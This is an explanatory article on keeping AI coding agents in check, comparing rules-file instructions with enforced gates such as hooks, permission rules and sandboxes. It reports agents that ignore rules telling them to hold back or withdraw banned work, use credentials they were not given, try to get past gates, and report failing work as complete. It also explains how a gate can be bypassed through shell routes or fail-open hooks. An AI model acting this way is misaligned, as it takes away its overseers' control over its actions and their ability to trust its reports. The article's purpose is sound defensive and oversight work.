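# Hard technical gates and soft instructions for controlling AI agents

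## What separates an instruction from a gate

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. A coding agent reads a software project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known coding agents.

People who give work to an AI agent usually have rules about how it should be done. For example, they may want the tests run before a release, or a design agreed before anyone writes code. They can tell the model the rule in words. This is an instruction, and it takes effect only if the model follows it. Or they can add a check to the software around the model that blocks the action until some condition holds. This check is a gate, and the condition is its prerequisite.

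### One turn of a coding agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) says that it "never acts on its own". The harness does everything else. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines the harness as the layer around the model that provides its tools and manages its input.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle step by step. Suppose a user asks for a feature that exports invoices. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as write a file or run a command. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model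 returns a final answer, which may be after hundreds of tool calls.

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a deliberately small agent for teaching and research whose central loop is 18 lines long. One line gets the model's next request, and another, ten lines down, runs it. Between those lines the request is only data and has not changed any file or started any command. Ark checks there whether the model has marked the task as finished and prints the request on the screen, but any other check could go there too.

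A rule can be placed in the text the model reads, where it may change what the model requests, or in the software between request and execution, where it changes what happens to the request. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, makes the same division between the model, which proposes next steps, and the harness, which determines what the model sees and what it can do.

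### The rule as a sentence

Take a team with two rules for its agent. No file may appear under src/, the folder that holds the program's source code, until someone has approved a design note. And nothing may be deployed, that is, put into service for users, until the tests pass. The cheapest way to introduce these rules is a rules file, a text file in the project with a name like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the harness loads as standing instructions:

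```
Do not create files under src/ until the design note is approved.
Do not deploy until the tests pass.
```

The harness only copies these lines into the prompt. In Claude Code, they arrive as a user message after the system prompt that sets the model's general behaviour. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the file as context rather than enforced configuration, with no guarantee of strict compliance. Codex also passes a user's standing instructions to the model as text, with lower priority than system and developer messages.

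*Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes between who decides that a mechanism runs and how strong its effect is. The harness loads a rules file in every session, but the rules are only advisory, so the agent may not follow them.

Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says that Claude follows a written prohibition most of the time, but can fail to do so in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it opens contains text planted to redirect it (an attack known as prompt injection). The guide calls an instruction the wrong tool for something that must never happen. Anthropic sells the model and has no obvious motive to understate how well it obeys. *Bounded Loops* (2026) makes the more general point that a requirement that exists only in the prompt is "addressed to the party whose compliance is in question".

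Ark uses an instruction where a gate was possible. During development, Valente noticed that the model sometimes produced patches for files it had never read, and that these patches were more likely to fail. He added a line to the system prompt telling the model not to edit a file it had not read in the current run. The model can still ignore that line. Ark's harness records every tool call with its arguments, so a few lines of code could enforce the rule by checking each patch against that record and sending it back if it edits an unread file. For a teaching tool, the instruction may well be good enough.

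Developers often instruct a model to follow a constraint without checking that it does. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined how agentic systems constrain the language models inside them. Developers enforced 78% of all the constraints in code, but 67% of the constraints that applied at the prompt stage were only requests to the model, and the program never checked whether the model complied. These included 268 constraints that code can always check, such as a maximum length for a list.

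Adding more procedure to an instruction does not turn it into a gate. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, complains that rules files "just add text". To prevent skipped steps, it recommends that the agent write its plan into a separate file, then review, test and tick off each step before starting the next. That may well help, but the tick-off procedure is itself an instruction, and nothing in the harness prevents the model from starting step four before ticking off step three. *Formal Skill* (2026) makes the same point about rules that set the order of steps, such as reproducing a failure before patching it. It notes that the software cannot block an early patch unless someone rebuilds the rule in code.

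### The rule as a gate

Here are the team's two rules again, now as a program that the harness runs between request and execution. The code is schematic.

```
before running a tool call:
    if it would create a file under src/
       and no approval of the design note is on record:
           do not run it; return "design note not approved"
    if it would deploy
       and the latest tests of this code did not pass:
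           do not run it; return "tests have not passed"
    otherwise, run it
```

The model can still request anything. Suppose it asks to create src/export.py before anyone has approved the design note. The file is not created, and the model receives a refusal instead of a result. *YUL* (2026) describes this behaviour for hooks, which are programs that the harness runs at fixed points of the loop, and adds that the agent can then retry with a corrected call. Here, the useful correction is to write the design note or ask for its approval. The refusal does not depend on whether the rules file is still in the prompt or whether the model took it into account.

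*EviACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a gate, in the context of automated program repair, as having three parts: the evidence it reads, the check it applies to that evidence, and the constraint it puts on the next action. For the src/ rule, the evidence is a record of approvals, the check is whether the record includes an approval of this particular note, and the constraint is that no call can create a file under src/ until it does. The deployment gate reads the test results, checks that the tests passed on the code about to ship, and blocks the deploy command until they have.

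Each of a gate's three parts can be defective while the other two are sound. An approval record that the agent can edit is poor evidence, however careful the check. Genuine test results from yesterday's code don't show whether today's code passes. With an instruction, the model has to recall the rule and then do all three jobs itself, which are finding the evidence, judging it and refraining from the action.

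Only some rules can be turned into gates by changing a setting. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) studied security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files and found that Claude Code could enforce about 4 to 16% of them through a built-in control, with no additional code, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule. It can enforce "Never run npm publish" (the command that releases a JavaScript package to the public) because the harness can recognise the command and deny it. No built-in control matches "Never put customer secrets in logs", because someone or something must decide what counts as a secret. The two rules look alike in the file, and the developer gets no signal about which one the software will enforce.

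Yan's search found only about two thirds of the eligible rules in a manually read sample. The study also did not count hooks as built-in controls, so its figures don't show how much a team could enforce with some programming. The team's src/ rule would probably count as unmatched by this standard, because a built-in setting can forbid all writing to src/ but can't check whether anyone has approved a note.

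### Advisory checks and approval prompts

An advisory check has evidence and a check but no constraint. If three tests fail, the harness shows the failures to the agent, but a deployment can still go ahead. This is more than an instruction offers, because the model no longer has to remember to look for the evidence or find it, but the model still decides what to do with the result.

An approval prompt lies between an advisory check and a gate. The harness shows the proposed action to a person and waits for them to allow or refuse it. Codex, for example, requires approval for tool calls marked as destructive. The prompt is a real constraint, since nothing runs during the wait. But no fixed check determines the answer, and a reviewer may give it without reading the test results. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) describes human review as a variable component in the decision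 rather than a fixed rule.

The team's src/ rule also involves a person's approval, but that person judges a document in advance, and the gate reads the record of that judgement. With an approval prompt, someone judges the action itself while the agent waits. Claude Code has a prompt with a purpose similar to that of the src/ rule. After presenting a plan, the agent must ask to proceed. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* includes a recipe for answering that prompt automatically, so the agent starts work without waiting for anyone.

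The table follows the deployment rule through all four forms.

| Form of the rule | The agent requests a deployment while tests are failing |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The deployment runs. The rule could only have worked earlier, by keeping the model from making the request. |
| Advisory check | The model sees the failures, and the deployment runs if the model still wants it. |
| Approval prompt | The deployment waits for a person, who may allow it. |
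| Gate | The deployment does not run, and the model receives the reason. |

Real systems also have controls that fall between these rows. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow a procedure, has a soft block, which withholds the call and returns an error that the agent can act on, and a hard stop, which ends the run. It also has a warning that withholds the call once. If the model's next call is identical, the framework treats it as a deliberate override and executes it. Such a warning can catch a slip, but it is closer to advice than to a gate because the model can override it.

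### The precedent in continuous integration

Programmers used gates long before they used agents. In continuous integration, or CI, a server automatically builds and tests each change before it joins the shared code. A team can mark a check as required, and the service that hosts the code then blocks the merge while that check fails. Without that setting, the same failure only puts a warning beside the change, and anyone with the right to merge can still do so. Only this setting turns the advisory check into a gate, since the check and its evidence stay the same. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes stopping agents' work at a required check before the merge, or one step later at a deploy gate, which fetches the evidence for the version about to ship and blocks it if the evidence is missing or fails the policy. The team in the example could put its deployment rule there, outside the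 agent. The src/ rule fits less well, because the agent has already written the file in its own copy by the time the change reaches the server.

### What "hard" leaves open

A hard gate enforces a rule without the model's cooperation, but it may not cover every route to the same effect. Anthropic's guide to hooks includes a script that stops Claude Code's editing tools from changing protected files, but warns that the agent can still change them with shell commands. Further rules block some of those commands, though the guide notes that other ways remain. The src/ rule is meant to control whether a file exists, so it has the same weakness if the gate checks only the file-writing tool, which is one of several ways to create a file.

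Enforcing a rule doesn't make it right or sufficient. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents a gate that checks an agent's proposed actions against a written policy. Of 260 labelled calls in its development data that would have changed stored data, 101 were incorrect, and 42 of those broke none of the gate's checks. The checks encoded the policy, but the errors concerned what the user had asked for. Similarly, the invoice feature could have an approved design note and pass all its tests but still export the wrong invoices.

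A gate can also produce a false block, meaning it refuses a legitimate action. A gate that blocks writes to src/ refuses an urgent repair that needs one new file there, just as it refuses a careless rewrite. People who write gates may have trouble noticing false blocks. *Bounded Loops* reports that gate authors document where their gates are too permissive but fail to notice where they are too strict. However, it bases this on 69 agent loops from its own project, with gates that its own authors wrote.

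## How reliably agents follow written instructions

A gate's value depends on how often the agent would break the rule without it. If an agent nearly always waited for an approved design note before creating files under src/, a gate there would add little beyond the occasional false block. Researchers measured compliance with written rules several times in 2026 and found rates for single rules ranging from 0% to 100%.

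### From the file to the model

An agent can follow a written rule only if the rule reaches the model. Claude Code reads the CLAUDE.md file in a project's main folder when a session starts, as McMillan explains in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026). It reads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder only when the work touches that folder, and by default it reads AGENTS.md only if CLAUDE.md imports it. The agent sees the rules in a project's contributor guide only if it opens that guide itself.

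A rule loaded into an agent's context is one passage among many. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected rules files from public projects and found a median length of 638 words and an average of about 24 instructions per file. The user's task comes after the rules file, followed by the output of every tool call, so hundreds of tool results may separate a rule from the action it governs.

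Written instructions still have a large effect. McMillan used a rules file to tell Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, none of 524 functions had the comment. In the matching condition with the file, 67.7% did. Nearly a third of the functions still lacked the comment, even though adding it takes one line and no judgement.

### Rules that agents always or never follow

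Voria and colleagues studied agents in real projects by linking 621 versions of rules files to 6,541 commits (recorded sets of changes) that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made while those versions were in force. From 14,902 candidate instructions, they kept the 6,552 that were explicit, asked for something concrete and left a trace in the files.

For each of these instructions, a language model wrote ten candidate checking scripts and ten test cases. Each test case had one invented commit that obeyed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two test cases and another script largely agreed with it. This gave them scripts for 4,123 instructions, and 2,053 of those had at least one real commit to check.

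Agents followed 54.4% of those 2,053 instructions in every applicable commit, 8.3% in only some, and 37.3% in none. The mean compliance rate was 59.8%, but very few instructions had a rate near that.

This differs from what a simple model of occasional slips would predict. If an agent complies with a rule 98% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that it complies at all 50 steps of a task is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The calculation is a reason for caution about long tasks, but it assumes that every step carries the same small risk.

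If agents had a 60% chance of following each rule in each commit, about 28% of rules would be either always followed or never followed across three commits. Among the rules that Voria and colleagues could check in at least three commits, 87.3% were either always followed or never followed.

An average compliance rate doesn't show how often an agent will break a particular rule. An agent may follow one rule through all 50 steps and break another at the first. A few commits can therefore show a team a lot about one rule and very little about the rule on the next line. Voria and colleagues warn that a reviewer who samples the well-followed rules will miss the ones that agents never follow.

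The split is probably less clean than these figures suggest. The median rule had only three applicable commits, and 540 rules had just one, which can only produce a score of 0% or 100%. One of the researchers also read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 67 implemented their instruction correctly. The most common fault was to treat an example from the rules file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement, which can make a script fail every commit, including compliant ones. Many other scripts reported compliance when they found nothing relevant to check, although the researchers filtered out most of these cases. Both errors tend to repeat across commits, so they would push scores towards 0% or 100%.

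There was also no comparison with agents that had not received the instruction, so some of the rules that agents always followed may describe what they would have done anyway.

The study also provides little evidence about whether agents would follow the example team's two rules, to have an approved design before writing code and to run the tests before deploying. These rules are mostly about process, which finished files rarely record. The researchers had to drop an instruction to run a style checker, for example, because nothing in the finished files shows whether the agent obeyed it. Instructions about building and running code made up 8.8% of the explicit, concrete instructions but only 2.9% of those that also left a trace in the finished files.

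### Long sessions and the wording of a rule

McMillan scored every function separately, so the experiment can show what happens within a session. It covered 1,650 sessions on two codebases, mostly with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, which now has a successor. McMillan varied the length of the rules file from 25 to 500 lines, the rule's position in it, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule.

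None of these had a detectable effect on compliance. Compliance was 60.0% with the shortest file and 64.0% with the longest. It was 64.1% with a contradictory instruction in AGENTS.md and 63.7% without one. The evidence that length and contradiction have no effect is fairly strong. For position and the number of files, the experiment could only rule out effects larger than about six percentage points.

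The task mattered much more. Agents added the comment to 71.3% of functions when they built a new analytics page but to only 45.1% when they reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on, with the odds dropping by 5.6% on average with each further function. At that rate, an 80% chance of compliance would drop to about 56% after twenty more functions.

The actual decline was very uneven. For one type of file in the analytics task, compliance was 98% in functions 1 to 3, 66% in functions 4 to 15, and 14% in functions 16 to 23. In another task, which added a login system, compliance did not trend downward overall. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data and asks for an independent replication before anyone relies on it.

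These results are compatible with the split that Voria and colleagues found, because their scripts gave each commit a single pass or fail. If an agent follows a rule in ten functions and forgets it in the eleventh, a strict script fails the whole commit, so a rule that agents mostly follow can look like one they never follow.

The wording of a rule is easier to change than the length of a session. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added a Python version of McMillan's comment rule to the rules files of 86 coding tasks. They worded it in four ways: as a direct order, an order with a reason, a condition ("If you add or modify a Python function ...") and a prohibition ("Never add or modify a Python function without ..."). A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment.

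| Agent and model | Direct order | Order with reason | Condition | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The conditional version did worse than either kind of order for the first three pairs. For the fourth, compliance was so low that the wording made no measurable difference. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a condition is easier to overlook because the model must first judge whether it applies. Otherwise, the best wording depended on the model. Adding a reason helped gpt-oss-120b but hurt Sonnet 5.

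The researchers tested only one sentence for each style, so some of the differences may come from the particular sentences they used. The tasks also came from only ten projects. Still, "Do not create files under src/ until the design note is approved" combines a prohibition with a condition, the two weakest forms for three of the four pairs. The team could rewrite it as an order, such as "Get the design note approved, then create files under src/." Nobody has tested whether this helps with a rule about approval.

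### Rules that require the agent to hold back

Agents seem to be much worse at stopping to wait, as the src/ rule requires, than at adding something to their work, as a comment rule requires. The best evidence comes from open-source projects, many of which now have rules about contributions written by AI. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 real issues from 49 projects with such rules. Each issue tested one rule, which required the agent to disclose that an AI did the work, run certain checks before submitting, leave a particular step to a human, or decline to contribute because the project banned AI contributions.

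The researchers first ran the agents on the unchanged projects. If an agent broke the rule, they sent it one message that named the rule and asked it to correct its submission.

| What the rule requires | Compliance without help, by agent | Violations corrected after the message, by agent |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17% to 40% | 55% to 97% |
| Run the required checks | 4% to 92% | 90% to 100% |
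| Leave a step to a human | 0% | 0% for three agents, 33% for one |
| Decline to contribute | 0% | 0% to 23% |

Part of the explanation is that the agents rarely saw the rules. In projects where the harness didn't load the relevant rule automatically, agents opened the file containing it in only 12 of 347 runs. Agents that ran the required checks without help were usually following their own habits, which differed between models. Codex with GPT-5.5 ran the checks in 92% of runs, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex ran them in 4%.

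Even when the researchers copied the exact rule into a file that every agent loads, three of the four agents never declined the banned work, and GPT-5.5 declined it in 3 of 30 runs. Ignorance of the rule therefore doesn't explain the failures to hold back. When a later message told the agents to withdraw their banned work, GPT-5.5 kept it in all 30 cases, while Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 withdrew it in 7 of 30.

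Yang and colleagues think that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist those that undo it, possibly because training never rewards a model for stopping. They also argue that a more capable model resists more. The evidence for the second claim is thin, since GPT-5.5 made no withdrawals in 30 runs and GPT-5.3-Codex made only two in 30.

Agents may follow the team's src/ rule more often than they follow a ban. A ban on AI contributions contradicts the task, because the user has asked for work that the project forbids, while a rule to wait for approval only delays that work. The nearest match in the study is the rule that leaves a step to a human, which was tested in only nine or ten valid runs per agent. An agent with no successes in nine runs could still have a true compliance rate as high as about 34%, but even that would be far too low for a rule the team cares about.

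### A rules file next to a gate

Only one of these experiments directly compared a rules file with a gate. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), independent researcher Sandeep Dhuri tested four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Dhuri compared their work with a 278-word rules file about secure programming, with no file, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules. Dhuri deposited the hypotheses and analysis code in a research archive before the run and switched off the agents' approval prompts.

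In the first part of the experiment, the agents did ordinary programming tasks in small projects. Claude Code did 20 tasks, and the other three agents did 12 or 13 each. Dhuri wrote tests for each task and hid them from the agents. He expected the rules file to reduce certain kinds of bug, but the agents produced none of those bugs even without the file.

The average pass rate on the hidden tests fell from 98.2% without the file to 90.9% with it. Almost all of the drop came from Codex CLI, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7% but passed every hidden test with the neutral file. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

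Codex CLI failed the hidden tests because it followed a rule in the file. The rule said that any operation a caller might retry, such as a payment, must require a unique key from the caller, so that sending the same request twice doesn't charge a customer twice. Two other rules said to implement exactly what the task asked for and to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. Codex CLI required the key for operations where the task had not mentioned one, and the hidden tests never sent a key.

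In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported the task complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its own tests passed, so a gate that required only those tests to pass would have accepted the work.

Dhuri accepts that this was a defensible reading of the file and that a better-written line might have avoided the problem. He had not planned the conflict between the rules, and his tests reflect his own interpretation of them. The projects were also tiny, with 5 to 12 hidden tests each, so one disputed reading could fail half of a project's tests. The drop therefore doesn't show that rules files generally make code worse, though the four agents did not all act on the same text in the same way.

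In the second part, Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode met four kinds of boundary:

- a service that refused a request while a forbidden alternative was available
- a destructive shortcut
- an instruction that Dhuri had planted in material the agent would read
- a recommendation to install an invented software package

For the first three, a gate between the agent and a simulated service checked each request against a fixed list and refused any request on it, without using a model to decide.

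Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 gated steps, three times without the rules file and twice with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked every one, including an attempt in which the agent sent seven requests. This perfect record was nearly guaranteed, since Dhuri wrote the list of forbidden requests in advance and the gate only had to match them. The number of attempts is more informative, because it suggests that most of these agents seldom tried to cross a boundary.

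An error in Dhuri's run script prevented the most important comparison. He had planned to test agents with and without the rules file, running each group once behind the gate and once without it. The script ran both groups only behind the gate, so the experiment can't show how often agents would have crossed these three boundaries with only the rules file to restrain them.

Only the agents given the neutral file used the simulated service without a gate. Their forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service itself refused them in three of those runs. These results can't show how agents given a different file would have behaved without a gate.

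The samples were also small. Each boundary had 15 runs per version of the file, below the minimum of 20 that Dhuri had set in advance for any verdict. The difference between three attempts without the file and two with it is too small to show an effect in either direction. Dhuri concludes that the file "acted as advice" on what he could measure, which the coding results support better than the boundary results do.

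### A limit in the prompt and a limit in the software

A cap on how long an agent may work is about the simplest rule to enforce, because the harness only has to count. Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, used both hard and soft limits while agents translated a large particle-physics program from Fortran to C++. Their own harness, CodeScribe, alternates between an agent that writes code and one that reviews it, and caps the number of model and tool calls each agent can make. It also rejects a tool call that has failed repeatedly and returns an error message so that the agent can try something else.

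The researchers then built the same loop in Claude Code, where the limits existed only as guidance in the prompt.

However, the two systems differed in more than enforcement. CodeScribe calls the model directly, so the researchers can choose the agent's tools and how much of each result goes into the prompt. It also adds a note before every model call with the current iteration number and the remaining budget. If CodeScribe's agent, which works under the enforced limit, finishes sooner, these reminders may be part of the reason. Claude Code keeps a memory folder outside the shared project files, and the folder's contents can affect how an agent behaves.

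Dhruv and colleagues report that, across 14 experiments, a writer-and-reviewer loop with enforced limits translated about as many files as a workflow that ran many agents in parallel, at about a third of the cost per file. The saving can't be attributed to enforcement, because the two designs divide the work so differently.

### What instructions do well

Voria and colleagues recommend enforcement for the rules that agents follow least, but they say projects still need written instructions to communicate intent. A gate on src/ can block a file when nobody has approved the design note, but an agent can't learn from the gate what the team wants from a design note or how to choose between two reasonable designs. An agent that knows only the gate's condition may write a note just good enough to get approval.

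Instructions can also cover actions that nobody thought to put on a list. In a small example from Dhuri's experiment, the projects in the tests with the destructive shortcut contained an access token that the agent had no permission to use. The gate refused requests to the destructive operation but let other requests through, including those that carried this token. Without the rules file, OpenCode used the token in all five runs, and it reached the simulated service each time. With the rules file, which included the line "never use a credential you were not given for the task", no such token reached the service in any of the five runs, although the gate stopped an attempt to use one in one of them.

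With the neutral file, a token reached the service in four of five runs, so the effect probably came from the rule and not just from having a file. Five runs per group is very little evidence, and Dhuri plans a larger test. But the rule applied to any credential the agent might find, while the gate covered only the operation on its list.

Instructions usually add little cost. In Dhuri's coding tasks, the rules file added about 3 cents to a three-step job that cost 78 cents in Claude Code without it. The job cost practically the same with the neutral file, so the added expense came from having a file at all, not from following its rules. Codex CLI, however, used about 24,000 more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per job with the rules file than with the neutral one. Results from other studies differ on the overall cost. Voria and colleagues cite one in which projects with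 an AGENTS.md file had 28.6% shorter agent runs, and another in which rules files raised costs by about 20%.

Changing an instruction takes only an edit to a text file, and a single sentence can have a large effect. Dhuri describes an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex CLI worked with rules files that no longer matched the code. The agents' choices agreed with the code only 4.2% of the time, but this rose to 91.4% after the researchers added one sentence to address the problem. Tsuchida and colleagues' figures suggest that such a gain may not carry over to another model, so a team that rewords a rule or changes its agent would need to measure compliance again.

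## Where an action can be stopped

A tool call passes through several points between the model's request and its effect on a file or server, and a team can put a gate at any of them.

| Where the gate sits | What information reaches it | What it can refuse | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of tools | Only which tools exist | Every use of a tool | Whoever configures the harness |
| A permission rule | The tool's name and arguments | Calls that match a pattern | The user, the project or an administrator |
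| A hook before the tool call | The full request, plus anything the hook's program looks up | Any call that triggers the hook | Anyone who can edit the hook's settings or program |
| An operating-system sandbox | The files and network addresses a process tries to reach | Any access outside the limits | Whoever sets the limits |
| A credential | Which account is asking, and with which permissions | Operations that the credential doesn't cover | Whoever issues it |
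| The server that receives the request | The request and the credential | Any request | The server's operator |

A gate close to the model receives a clear description of one request, while a gate further out receives less information about the request's purpose but can block the same effect however the agent tries to cause it.

### Tools and permission rules

The simplest measure is to remove a tool, because a model can't use a file-writing tool that the harness doesn't have. But the team in the example needs its agent to write the design note and, later, the code. The team could remove the shell, the tool that runs typed commands, but then the agent couldn't run the tests. Removing one tool also leaves any others that do the same job. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains that on Windows computers without the program Git Bash, Claude Code has no Bash shell tool, but the agent can still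 run commands through PowerShell.

Permission rules are more selective. In Claude Code, the pattern `Bash(git push *)` matches `git push` commands, and `Edit(src/**)` matches edits to files under src/. A rule can allow matching calls, deny them or require the user's approval. If a call needs approval and nobody is there to give it, as in an unattended run, Claude Code denies the call.

Since these rules can't check for an approved design note, the team needs a hook that denies writes to src/ until the approval exists and doesn't intervene after that. A rule that denies all writes to src/, combined with a hook that allows them after approval, wouldn't work because Claude Code still applies its deny and ask rules when a hook returns "allow".

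### A new file passes through a hook

Suppose the agent asks to create src/export.py for the invoice feature before anyone has approved the design note. Claude Code has an event called PreToolUse, which fires after the model has produced a tool call and before the harness runs it. The team has registered a hook for this event and limited it to the Write tool, so Claude Code starts the team's program and sends it a description of the call. In shortened form:

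```json
{
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "cwd": "/home/user/invoices",
  "permission_mode": "default",
  "tool_name": "Write",
  "tool_input": {
    "file_path": "/home/user/invoices/src/export.py",
    "content": "..."
  }
}
```

The program could look like this, where `approval-check` stands for whatever the team uses to find out whether the note has approval:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
path=$(jq -r '.tool_input.file_path')
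if [[ "$path" == */src/* && ! -e "$path" ]]; then
  if ! approval-check; then
    echo "Design note not approved." >&2
    exit 2
  fi
fi
exit 0
```

The second line extracts the path with jq, a small program for reading structured data. The third line checks whether the path contains a folder called src and whether the file does not exist yet. It needs both tests because the Write tool also overwrites existing files, and the team's rule covers only new ones.

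For src/export.py, both tests succeed and the approval check fails. The program prints its message and ends with exit code 2. An exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes, and for this event 2 makes Claude Code block the action, so it doesn't create the file. The model receives the message as the tool's error, along with the names of the event, the tool and the hook's command.

The program could also exit with code 0 and print a "deny" decision with a reason, which has the same effect. If several hooks return different decisions about a call, a denial overrides the others, so adding a hook can't loosen a gate that another hook enforces.

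If the file isn't under src/, the program ends with exit code 0 and prints nothing. Claude Code then applies its normal permission rules, which may still deny the call or ask the user about it.

Claude Code always gives the hook the full path, so the agent can't get around a path check by writing the same path in a shorter form. But on Windows the path arrives with backslashes, so a test for `/src/` never matches and the call continues as though the rule didn't apply. Anthropic recommends converting the backslashes to forward slashes before running the test.

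Matching against the full path can also cause false blocks. If a developer keeps the project in a folder such as /home/user/src/invoices, every new file in the project matches the pattern, including the design note. The team could instead check whether the file is in the project's own src/ folder. But when Claude Code works in a worktree, a second copy of the project in another folder, the setting that names the project's location still points to the first copy, so a hook that relies on this setting would miss new files in the second copy.

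### When the gate itself breaks

The hook is a program, and programs crash. The table shows what Claude Code does by default with the request for src/export.py.

| How the hook ends | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| Exit code 0 and no output | Normal permission rules apply |
| Exit code 0 and a "deny" decision | Claude Code blocks it and gives the model the reason |
| Exit code 2 | Claude Code blocks it and gives the model the error message |
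| Exit code 1, or any other code, without a valid decision | The request continues, and the user gets an error notice |
| The program is missing | The request continues, and the user gets an error notice |
| The program runs past its time limit | Claude Code cancels the hook, and normal permission rules apply |

A gate is fail-open if it lets the action through when it breaks, and fail-closed if it stops the action. Claude Code's hooks are mostly fail-open by default. A mistyped filename in the settings therefore removes the gate, and the only sign is a notice that the user may not read. Anthropic specifically warns about exit code 1, which Unix programs conventionally use to report failure. A hook that uses this code to reject a forbidden file reports an error but doesn't block the action. The default time limit for a hook of this kind is 600 seconds, so a stalled check can hold up the agent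 for ten minutes and then let the action through.

In recent versions of Claude Code, the team can make its hook fail-closed by setting the `onFailure` option to "block". A crash, a missing program, a timeout or an unreadable answer then blocks the call. Anthropic suggests testing this by leaving out the hook's program and asking the agent to do something harmless. If the call goes through, the hook is still fail-open.

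The option only helps when Claude Code can detect the failure. If jq is missing from the computer, the team's program gets an empty path, finds no src folder in it and ends with exit code 0, which Claude Code treats as success. A hook can also fail to run because its pattern is wrong. One hook can cover all the tools that Claude Code uses from an outside server through a standard called MCP, but if the team enters the server's name without the wildcard that should follow it, the pattern matches no tool. A team can find both faults by requesting an action that the gate should refuse and checking that the gate refuses it.

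The default can also differ between computers. On Windows without Git Bash, a failing hook can block the call even if nobody has set the option. Once someone installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds Git Bash, the same hook lets the call through. A developer who installs an unrelated program could therefore turn a fail-closed gate into a fail-open one.

Fail-closed gates have a drawback too. If the team's hook breaks, the agent can't create any file, even outside src/, until someone repairs it. The better choice probably depends on how easily someone can undo the action. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), which describes a harness for agents on a user's own computer, lists fail-closed execution among the protections against irreversible effects, such as deleting, sending or publishing something. A stray source file is easy to delete, so the team might accept a fail-open hook for src/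 and insist on a fail-closed one for deployment.

### Who can switch a hook off

Claude Code reads hooks from several settings files. A developer's personal file applies to all their projects, but sessions that run on Anthropic's cloud service don't read it. A file in the project applies to everyone who works on the project, but that file and the hook's program are among the files the agent edits, so the team has to protect both. A separate setting turns off all hooks, and a user can apply it to a single run.

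An organisation's administrator can place hooks in managed settings, and users can't disable those from their own files. The administrator can also allow only managed hooks to run. This prevents users from adding hooks that approve actions automatically, but it also stops the hooks in project files. If the team's src/ gate is in the project file, it won't run unless the administrator copies it into the managed settings.

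These details are specific to Claude Code. A team that also uses Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor or one of Google's coding agents would have to find out which of that product's events can block an action, what happens when the check crashes and whether an administrator can lock the settings.

### Every route to the same file

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published principles for protecting information in computer systems. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. A single unchecked route defeats the rule, however good the checks on the other routes are.

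The team's hook falls short of this because it checks only the Write tool, and the agent can also create files through the shell or a tool from an outside server. The agent may use one of these routes without trying to evade the rule, for example by running a program that generates source files because that is the normal way to do the job.

Some actions don't involve a tool call by the model. When a user types the name of a stored procedure (Claude Code calls these skills), the harness loads it directly and PreToolUse doesn't fire. Another event covers this case, and Anthropic gives the example of a hook that blocks a typed deployment command unless an approval file exists. The team would need a hook on each event to cover a deployment skill that either the user or the model can start.

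Extending the hook to the shell could fix the src/ rule, but the hook would have to interpret a line of text, because a shell request has no field with the new file's path. Claude Code helps by splitting a compound command into its parts and comparing each part with a pattern. If it can't determine what the command runs, it starts the hook anyway, and the hook's program has to interpret the command. Refusing every command the program can't interpret would block a lot of legitimate work, but allowing them would leave a gap in the rule. Anthropic calls the pattern matching best-effort and advises using permission rules for a firm allow or deny.

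Claude Code can also run a hook when a watched file changes on disk, whatever changed it. This catches changes that a hook on Write misses, but it runs too late to prevent them. The harness can also list the files that a shell command changed, although the list may be incomplete, and Anthropic advises using it to find files for review, not to enforce a policy. Both checks are advisory. The team could learn from them that src/export.py appeared without an approved note, but someone would then have to remove the file.

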